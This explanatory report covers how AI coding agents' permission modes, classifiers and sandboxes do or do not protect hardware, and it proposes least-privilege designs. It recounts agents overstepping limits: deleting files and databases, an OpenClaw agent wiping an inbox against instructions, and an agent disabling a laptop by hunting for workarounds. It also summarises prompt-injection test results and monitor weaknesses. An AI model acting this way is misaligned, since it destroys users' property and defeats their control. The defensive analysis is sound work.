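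Claude Code relies more on reviewing actions than on enforcing a boundary. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026, sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions in place of the user. Claude Code can generally read files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

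Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code because users rarely refused permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

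The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was promoting its own product. But the decline over a session is a good reason not to depend on approval prompts alone. Most of the 97% were probably safe commands that deserved approval, which is also why people stop reading the prompts.

A careful reader would recognise the commands in the experiment as dangerous, but many commands that put hardware at risk look harmless. Anthropic's published list of actions that the classifier blocks by default includes sending private data elsewhere, changing live systems and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The list does not mention firmware, voltage, cooling or the amount of data written. The classifier might still have stopped the upgrade on Shlegeris's desktop, since Shlegeris had asked only for a login. It seems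 less likely to stop a script that adjusts the backlight at the user's request.

If a user tells Claude to leave the firmware alone, the classifier will treat that instruction as a reason to block an action. Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Codex has an optional review in which a second agent answers the approval requests. As of June 2026, Codex still asked the user by default. The reviewer looks only at actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, and checks them for data leaks, password searches, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. If the review itself fails, the action does not run. Disabling a laptop would presumably count as destructive, if the reviewer could foresee it.

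### Full access and the deleted files

Full access in Codex removes the sandbox's file and network limits and the approval prompts. OpenAI advises turning off the sandbox only where something else already isolates the programs. Its Windows guide warns that Codex might then take destructive actions that lead to data loss, but doesn't mention damage to the computer.

Claude Code's equivalent is called bypass permissions mode, and Anthropic says to use it only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. A container gives programs their own view of the files and network while sharing the computer's kernel. In figures from mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in this mode. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those ran inside a container, so the share that ran directly on a user's computer could be much smaller.

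Both modes remove the maker's limits but leave the operating system's in place, so neither gives the agent administrator privileges that the account lacks. With full access in an ordinary account, an agent still can't normally set the processor's voltage. If the account has administrator privileges, hardware protections may be all that prevents the agent from accessing the firmware.

Anthropic's Claude Code keeps two safeguards in bypass mode. On Linux and macOS, it won't start in this mode as root or through sudo, a command that runs other programs as root, unless it detects that it is already inside a sandbox. The mode does start from a Mac's usual administrator account, which isn't root. Claude Code also asks for confirmation before any deletion it recognises as covering the whole system or the user's home folder, and by default it denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes.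 A deletion of the whole system disabled the MSI notebook. Anthropic cautions that the check can miss some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported that developers had seen the model delete files and entire production databases. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions in July 2026 in a reply reproduced by Willison (2026). OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened with full access on and with neither a sandbox nor automated review. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting for the home folder's location, and had then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake.

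Techzine wrote that this was "almost always" the situation, a stronger claim than Sottiaux's "most commonly". Sottiaux gave no count, so the proportion is unknown.

The explanation also doesn't show that full access made the model more careless. In a sandbox, the same mistake would mostly have produced an error message, because Codex may write to the project folder but not to most of the home folder. Few people would have reported that to OpenAI. The reports are therefore good evidence that the sandbox limits the damage from such mistakes, but weak evidence of how often the model makes them.

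### OpenClaw and the whole computer

Some people routinely give an agent full access. OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for instructions. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, including email, calendar, files and programs. In the same article, James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, said that far too many people installed it on personal devices without a virtual machine or any other isolation.

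In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting the messages in Yue's inbox, even though Yue had told it to confirm before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote, and described running to the Mac mini where the agent was working.

The request for confirmation seems to have been an instruction to the model, which the model could fail to follow. An approval prompt in Codex or Claude Code is part of the harness, so the command waits for approval whatever the model does. Yue also had no working way to stop the agent remotely. Messages to it did not help, and someone further from home would have had to wait to stop it. Such a delay also matters for wear and heat, which build up while a program runs.

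No damage to the Mac mini was reported. Running an agent on a separate computer keeps it from damaging the hardware of other computers, but the agent can still use its logins, so the inbox was as exposed as it would have been on Yue's main machine. A separate computer would also not protect a connected boiler that the agent could log in to.

Krebs on Security reports that an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

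### How the layers compare for hardware

Anthropic compares sandboxes, containers, virtual machines and cloud sessions by what they isolate, and considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation. In *Sandbox security*, OpenAI advises developers to run agents' work in isolated environments such as virtual machines. Both companies discuss files, passwords and network access, but not heat, voltage, firmware or drive wear.

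The table shows how the same layers apply to hardware. Its entries are inferences from how each layer works, not test results. They assume the agent has no administrator rights on the real computer and nobody has loosened the usual settings. "If set" means the layer can limit the effect but normally does so only when somebody configures it to.

| Layer | Heat | Voltage | Firmware | Peripherals | Drive wear |
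|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Sandbox | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Container | If set | Yes | Yes | Mostly | If set |
| Virtual machine | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | If set |
| Separate machine | Moved to that machine | Moved | Moved | Moved | Moved |

**Heat.** A program running under an ordinary account can keep the processor busy indefinitely, and a sandbox that checks only files and network addresses doesn't prevent this. Container software can cap processor use, but Docker sets no cap by default. A virtual machine can't use the whole chip if its owner gave it only some of the cores. The computer's thermal protection works in every case because it doesn't depend on any of these layers.

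Changing a processor's voltage requires administrator privileges on the physical computer. An agent can be an administrator inside a virtual machine without having those privileges, because the processor it controls there is simulated.

An ordinary account can't normally change the startup firmware or its settings, but some Linux distributions let certain users install signed firmware without a password, and a webcam may accept new firmware over an ordinary USB connection. A virtual machine has its own simulated firmware, stored as a file. If an agent ruins it, the owner can delete the virtual machine and make another. This makes virtual machines useful for experiments, but an agent inside one can't dim the laptop's real screen. Because the protection comes from cutting the agent off from the hardware, it suits tasks that don't involve the hardware, including most programming.

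**Peripherals.** Ordinary accounts have to be able to play sound, so account permissions don't stop an agent from doing so. A sandbox's network rules block an agent's commands from reaching smart-home services until the user allows access, but they don't block an agent that works through the user's browser. Containers normally have no access to speakers, cameras or USB devices. Desktop virtual machines often connect to the host's sound automatically, so an agent inside one could still play something unsuitable through a laptop's small speakers.

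A sandbox controls where a program may write, but the Codex logging fault wore down drives by writing to a folder that Codex was supposed to write to. Containers and virtual machines usually store their data on the host machine's physical drive. A virtual machine's maximum disk size limits how much data the disk holds at one time, not how much a program writes to it over the years.

A limit on writing speed works better, and some container and virtual machine software offers one. A program held to 1 MB a second could write at most about 86 GB a day, or 32 TB a year. Rui Fan's computer wrote about 20 times as fast. But a limit that low would make ordinary work very slow, since saving 10 GB would take almost three hours.

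Running an agent on a separate machine shifts the risk to a cheaper or more replaceable computer, but doesn't prevent damage. This works well for firmware experiments, but less well for wear if the second machine is a small board with a few gigabytes of flash memory. In a cloud session, the risk moves to the provider. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and Claude's runs in Anthropic's virtual machines, so neither adds wear to users' own drives.

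Layers can also be combined, and Anthropic suggests running its sandbox inside a container or virtual machine. The sandbox then adds little protection for hardware, because the outer layer already separates the agent from the devices and neither layer does much to reduce heat and wear.

### Safety tests and published guidance

Safety tests for computer-use agents focus on information, money and obedience to the user. OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark, has 150 tasks covering deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and model mistakes. The harms include harassment, disinformation and leaked data. The agent works in a virtual machine with programs such as an email client and a browser. Hardware damage isn't one of the categories, and the setup could hardly have measured it, because a virtual machine has no real battery, fan or embedded controller.

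A test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 also left out physical side effects. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, some of them in a browser that the agent operated through screenshots. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm such as leaked data, fraud or stolen passwords. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automated review and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since changed its reviewer, so the difference between the two companies may be out of date. The gap between the two Codex modes is more relevant here because it suggests that review prevents many harmful actions but not all.

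Anthropic has also graded the harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A reversible change to a local file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. A disabled laptop is hard to score because the damage may be irreversible but affects one person and no important data, so a grader could reasonably place it almost anywhere in the lower half. Storage wear would probably go unscored, because nothing in the session record would look wrong.

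System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, include some tests of destructive behaviour. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, measures whether the model avoids destroying data, including the user's own changes. VeriHarm-Bench tests for similar behaviour. These results are only indirect evidence of how a model will treat hardware. A model that takes care not to delete a user's work may also be more careful with a device, but only if it knows the device is at risk.

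OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software security risks, published a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. It includes hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges and unexpected code execution, but none of the ten headings concerns hardware. OWASP's separate list for language models has an entry on "unbounded consumption", which covers requests that overload a model or run up its costs, not drive wear. The list's advice on excessive agency is more helpful. It recommends giving an agent fewer tools, fewer permissions and less freedom to act without approval. These limits would have reduced the risk to Darcy's Surface.

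NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework says that a safe AI system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. This includes not bricking a laptop, since a laptop is property, but the framework doesn't translate the requirement into a test or a permission.

NIST covers firmware separately, in its 2018 guidelines on firmware resiliency. Devices that follow them reject unauthorised changes, detect corrupted firmware and can restore it. The guidelines apply to embedded controllers and drives as well as the startup firmware. A laptop built this way should survive many mistakes by an agent, whatever account the agent used. But the guidelines are voluntary and mainly meant for manufacturers, and an owner deciding how much access to give an agent usually can't easily tell whether a particular laptop follows them.

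## Permission designs that take hardware damage into account

Most owners can't check how well a laptop's firmware protects itself, but they can choose what an agent's account may do. The usual guide to that choice is least privilege, one of eight principles for designing secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, quotes the original wording for a computer security course: every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from "an accident or error", so the principle covers a well-meaning agent's mistakes as well as attacks.

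Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly concerned with programs' access to stored information, and permission lists for agents still follow that pattern. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests permissions for files, the command line, the network, messages, credentials and other tools. Some of the agents that damaged hardware would have complied with such a list. Copilot needed no private files or network connection to disable the Surface, and Codex wrote its logs to its own folder. These permissions are also either granted or refused, whereas heat and wear depend on how much a program does and for how long.

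*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle and advises against running agents with "excessive host-level access". To decide what is excessive, an owner has to know what an agent could do to the machine with each permission.

### Two questions about each permission

For hardware, it helps to classify permissions by whether their effects are reversible and whether those effects outlast the task. The table gives examples and a reasonable default for each combination.

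| | Ends with the task | Outlasts the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A dimmer screen: allow within limits | A new driver or startup entry: save the old version, then tell the user |
| Irreversible | A loud noise at night: allow within limits, or ask | Drive wear: set a budget. New firmware with no way back: ask |

Whether an owner can undo an effect depends on their tools as well as the device, as in Doug Brown's repair of the old eMachines board.

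Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. An agent may act freely if nothing changes, and may act and then report if it can restore the earlier state exactly. It needs permission or an agreed budget if it can only compensate for a change, at a known cost. It has to ask each time if recovery is hard, and should never act on its own if the effect is irreversible. They put changes to physical state in the class where recovery is hard. That seems right for firmware, but taken literally it would also require a prompt before dimming a screen. A rule based on whether the effect outlasts the task avoids this, because the harness can reset the brightness when the agent finishes.

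In this scheme, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and an agent that can write it back without help. The change must also have stayed private, which matters more for messages than for hardware. An agent that copies a laptop's firmware before changing it has the record, but if the change stops the laptop from starting, an agent running on that laptop can't write the copy back. A backup that is enough to reverse a file edit may therefore not be enough to reverse a firmware change.

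Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved version of a whole file always erased any later changes made by someone else. Restoring old firmware settings could likewise remove a startup entry that the owner has added since.

Permission systems need to treat wear separately from other hardware damage. Each write to a solid-state drive causes permanent wear, but so little that asking for approval every time would be absurd. A limit on the total amount an agent can write makes more sense.

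### An agent asked to dim a screen

Suppose a user asks an agent to dim a laptop's screen. The laptop's owner could give the agent administrator rights, direct access to the embedded controller, or a function that only sets the brightness.

An agent with administrator rights can use the normal brightness control, but it can also install drivers, change firmware settings and send raw requests to the controller. Granting these rights takes no preparation if the user already works from an administrator account, which is probably why people do it. However, the user, or whatever reviews the agent's commands, then has to recognise every dangerous one.

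Direct access to the controller could be enough to cause the same damage on a laptop like Darcy's Surface, because the controller also manages the battery and fans. This access looks much narrower, since the agent can't delete the operating system or install software, and a permission list would show a single device. It is useful when the normal control is missing, for instance while somebody is writing a new driver. An administrator can set it up in a few minutes, but like membership of the serial group, it tends to stay in place after it's no longer needed.

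A bounded function accepts only a brightness level, say from 10% to 100%, and passes it to the operating system's normal control. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar arrangement as a "protected subsystem", whose contents other programs can reach only through designated entry points. The agent can't send any other request, so its worst mistake is an uncomfortable brightness. The lower limit keeps the screen readable, so the user can change it back. If the normal control is missing, the function returns an error and changes nothing.

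Somebody has to write and maintain such a function for each setting, although the login service on Linux already provides most of what is needed for brightness. The larger drawback is that the agent can't dim a screen whose normal control is broken. It has to report the problem and stop, as one Slashdot reader thought Copilot should have done.

A brightness tool must check the requested level every time an agent uses it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the agent frameworks it audited controlled which tools an agent could use but did not, by default, authorise each call. Such a framework would let an agent use the brightness tool without checking whether the level made sense.

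The owner also has to remove tools that give the agent broader access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. In over 30% of cases, six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary when a less powerful one would have worked. An agent that has both a brightness function and an administrator's terminal can use the terminal instead of the function.

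### An agent that loads firmware onto circuit boards

A bounded function works less well when the task itself is to try out risky changes. Suppose an agent is developing the firmware for a small sensor board. It has to load each new version onto a real board to see whether it works, and some versions will fail. No function can accept only good firmware, because nobody knows yet which versions are good. The owner can still keep the consequences of a failure small.

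Spare boards help most, because if the agent ruins one, the work can continue on another, and the owner can compare the two to find out whether the fault lies in the firmware or in the board. The agent should run on a computer that doesn't depend on the board, so that the agent still works after a failed attempt.

The agent should be able to write to only one named board. Adding it to the serial group would give it access to every serial device connected to the computer, perhaps including a finished product. The loading function can instead check the board's serial number and stop if it doesn't match the named board's. A port name is a poor substitute because it may refer to a different device after someone unplugs a cable.

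The owner also needs a recovery method and should test it before the agent starts. Many boards keep a small startup program in memory that ordinary updates don't overwrite, and this program can accept new firmware after an update fails. Other boards need an external programming device. If the device stays connected, the agent can restore the board itself, which meets Waghmare and Sufi's condition that the agent can write the earlier state back without help. A failed update that would be a hard brick on a laptop then takes about a minute to reverse.

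Some risks remain even with good recovery. Some chips have irreversible settings, such as a permanent lock, which the loading function should exclude. Flash memory on small boards also wears out. If a chip tolerates 10,000 rewrites, an agent that loads a new version every minute will use them up in a week, so the function should count rewrites. A board that controls a motor or heater can also damage other things. The owner can disconnect the motor or heater during early tests and use a power supply that limits the current.

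These measures require some spare parts and perhaps an afternoon of preparation. They suit a board that costs a few dollars, but not an expensive, one-of-a-kind prototype. For the prototype, the agent could test its firmware in a simulation, as Claude did before Brown's second attempt, and a person could decide when to load it.

### Budgets for writing and power

Since June 2026, Codex has let users set a budget for tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Codex reminds the model when the budget is running low and stops the current turn when it runs out. *Beyond Token Budgets*, a post from the same month, argues that disk use, disk write speed and background processes need similar limits, which Codex did not have. It proposes a warning at 80% of each limit, a message to the model at 95%, and a pause at 100% while the user decides what to do. Its example limit for disk writes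 is 1 MB a minute when the agent is idle. Codex wrote 207 MB a minute on one MacBook Air while almost idle, about 200 times that limit.

A daily write allowance is more practical than a speed limit for a working agent, because the agent can still save a large file quickly. An agent that wrote 100 GB every day would take more than 16 years to reach the 600 TB of writes that a typical 1 TB drive is rated for. Rui Fan's computer would have used up that daily allowance in less than an hour and a half. Someone who builds very large programs might need more, but could raise the limit after seeing what the writes were for.

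The operating system, not the harness, should count disk writes, because Codex's own harness caused the excessive writes. Linux can put a program and everything it starts into a control group, a set of processes that the kernel measures and limits together. *AgentCgroup* (2026) applies control groups to coding agents. A group can have a soft memory limit, above which the kernel slows it down, and a hard limit, at which the kernel ends processes. The kernel can also freeze a whole group until somebody decides what to do with it. Control groups can limit write speed and processor use too, but a separate program would have to add up the day's writes. The group must include the harness as well as the model's commands, or the count would miss logging like Codex's.

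A power budget could combine a cap on processor use with a time limit for each job. Limiting jobs to half of a laptop's cores would slow long builds but keep the machine cooler, and the time limit would stop a test that would otherwise run forever. The budget should not interrupt a firmware update, because stopping one halfway can disable the device.

### Default refusal, signatures and switches

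Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that a program should have no access until somebody has a reason to grant it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to find, because a program that wrongly lacks access fails and its user complains, whereas nobody may notice a program that wrongly has access. For example, an agent that can't update a webcam will produce an error message the first time it tries, but one that has this permission without needing it may cause no trouble for years.

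The same principle suggests that permissions should end with the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this is feasible for agents. Companies usually grant people permissions by job, because nobody could adjust them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions it needs when somebody assigns the task.

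Requiring signed updates adds protection in the device itself, but not against a faulty official update like Framework's. Developers also need to load their own firmware, so the owner must be able to approve other keys or turn the signature check off. The agent should not be able to do either.

A physical switch can block writes to the firmware chip even when an update has a valid signature. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two separate keys, like a bank's safe deposit box, so that no single accident or deception can defeat the protection. With a switch, the agent can prepare the update, but only a person at the machine can allow it to be installed. This works badly for servers in a distant data centre, because someone would have to visit each one to install a firmware security fix.

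### Approval for irreversible steps

People pay more attention to approval prompts when they see fewer of them, so it makes sense to reserve prompts for steps that are hard to undo. A prompt should also explain what recovery would involve. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out a sequence of recovery actions for a person to inspect before approving anything. A prompt for a firmware update should state that recovering from a failed attempt would require a chip programmer and a saved copy of the firmware, and whether the owner has them. Most people could make a sensible decision from that, even if they couldn't judge the command itself.

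*Parallax* (2026) relies more on undoing mistakes. Its system saves the state of a file, configuration or database before the agent does anything destructive. The paper states that "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." This is wrong for hardware, since no saved copy will restore a drive's worn cells. *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, such as sending an email. Firmware changes without a recovery method should also require approval, even though they happen inside the computer.

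### Progent

Several research systems already enforce least privilege for agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checking program between an agent and its tools. The program's rules specify which tools the agent may use and what values it may give them. For example, a rule might let an agent send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, only to a user called alice. Progent blocks any action that no rule allows.

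In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules for what the agent may do, based on the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An ordinary logic program then compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise, somebody has to approve them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other data to hijack an agent. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent remained about as good at its ordinary tasks. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

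Progent has no rules written for devices, but its language could express some. It can compare numbers, and a brightness tool has only one number to check, so a rule could allow only levels within a range. But a coding agent does much of its work through a terminal, where a rule can check only the text of a command. A script's name doesn't show whether it dims the screen or rewrites the firmware. If someone adds Progent to a finished agent from outside, it also can't check the agent's built-in tools, which often include the terminal. Progent doesn't yet cover agents that click on a screen, although Shi and colleagues suggest that rules could confine clicks to certain regions.

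Progent's default message for a blocked action tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and finish the task. This helps when a rule has blocked an email to the wrong address, but after a refused hardware request it would encourage the kind of search that disabled Darcy's laptop. The default would need to change for hardware, and Progent's other options, stopping the agent or asking the user, are both better choices.

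The guarantee against silent expansion is strong, but it only preserves the rules as written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete rules. If the model writing a rule fails to account for the harm a request could do to a laptop, the rule may permit that request from the start. The attack benchmarks would not reveal this failure, because it can happen without an attack.

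### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) controls an agent's access to online accounts such as Gmail, Dropbox and Zoom. These services already publish permissions that each cover a group of operations, for example one for reading calendar events and another for changing them. MiniScope gives each permission a weight based on how many operations it allows, then selects the set with the lowest total weight that covers every operation in the agent's plan. The user then sees choices like those on a phone: allow once, allow for this session, always allow or refuse.

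The checks added 1% to 6% to the time an agent took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted the user for confirmation in 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Zhu and colleagues also found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra operations included deleting emails, although the connector was supposed to be read-only.

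MiniScope does not cover devices on the user's computer, and to do so it would need a published list of operations for each one. By default, it also rates permissions as more sensitive the more operations they allow. It could therefore rate a permission to replace a device's firmware, which may allow only one operation, as less sensitive than a permission to play, pause and skip music, which allows three. Developers can change the weighting, but someone would have to decide how much worse it is to break a device than to play an unwanted song.

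### Systems that include devices

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to covering hardware. It deals with MCP servers, small programs that give agents access to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. These servers often run with all the user's privileges. On Android, the operating system checks whether an app may use the camera or microphone, but *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that MCP servers have no equivalent. Each server is responsible for its own checks, and some make none.

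AgentBound gives each server a list of permissions and runs the server in a container that enforces it. The list includes the camera, microphone, speaker and screen capture as well as files and the network. Bühler and colleagues generated lists automatically for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who responded judged 80.9% correct without changes. Enforcement added an average of 0.6 milliseconds.

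The detailed controls, however, cover only files, network addresses and environment variables, a kind of program setting. Bühler and colleagues describe device access through a container as "all-or-nothing", so a server allowed to use the speaker can play any sound. For finer control, they suggest a trusted companion program, which could work much like Asahi's speaker protection. The list has no entry for firmware, voltage or the amount of data written.

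Waghmare and Sufi's classes mention physical changes, but their recovery tests used files, a version control system, databases and web browsers. Their main results also show that actions are hard to classify. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with 75. In 67 of the others, the reviewed rating was stricter. Part of the disagreement was about who could perform the recovery. Who could restore firmware would likewise differ between Brown's workshop and an ordinary home.

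### Who should prevent the damage

An agent rarely needs to be root. A small background service can hold the privilege and offer the agent one bounded function. This is safer than relying on the kernel's immutable firmware settings, which an agent with administrator rights could unlock. It also avoids the problem Lennart Poettering raised when he objected to protecting firmware settings, which was that root can ruin a system anyway. Some tasks, such as upgrading a kernel, need administrator rights. The agent can prepare those in a virtual machine and leave the final step on the real computer to the user.

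A harder problem is that people approve prompts without reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a company whose users approved 93% of prompts, close to Anthropic's later figure. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless sessions, their system would have requested approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times a session, which is often enough that someone who uses an agent all day would soon stop reading the prompts.

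Progent's results are more encouraging. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having a program approve every request for more permissions, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time on AgentDojo. Most of the reduction came from the narrow starting rules, which alone lowered the rate to 2.5%. Careful human review reduced it to zero. Approval therefore works best as an addition to tight defaults. Firmware prompts would also be rare, because most people update firmware only a few times a year. A switch on the machine is also harder to press absent-mindedly than a key.

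Limits make agents less useful, probably by more than the published tests show. Progent and MiniScope lost little speed or ability, but their tasks mostly used well-defined tools for email, calendars and similar services, whereas much of a coding agent's value comes from solving problems that nobody wrote a function for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging permission systems by the attacks they stop, how often they wrongly refuse and how much work they give users. Limiting hardware access should reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly, because few programming tasks require access to the embedded controller or the voltage regulator. People who write drivers are an exception, but they can give the agent a spare machine.

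Chen and Oswald favor a hardware fix that would prevent even root from causing physical damage. This is the best solution for sudden destruction because it protects against every program, including those no agent wrote. But a laptop's owner can't add a voltage limit to its regulator, and several of the reportedly affected Surface models no longer receive firmware updates.

Responsibility for preventing hardware damage should be divided according to who has the necessary information. The manufacturer knows which voltages and requests would destroy a device, so it should block them. The developer of a harness knows what the program writes in the background and should limit those writes. Only the owner knows whether there is a spare machine, a saved copy of the firmware or a hardware programmer to restore it with. An owner with none of these should deny the agent access to firmware.
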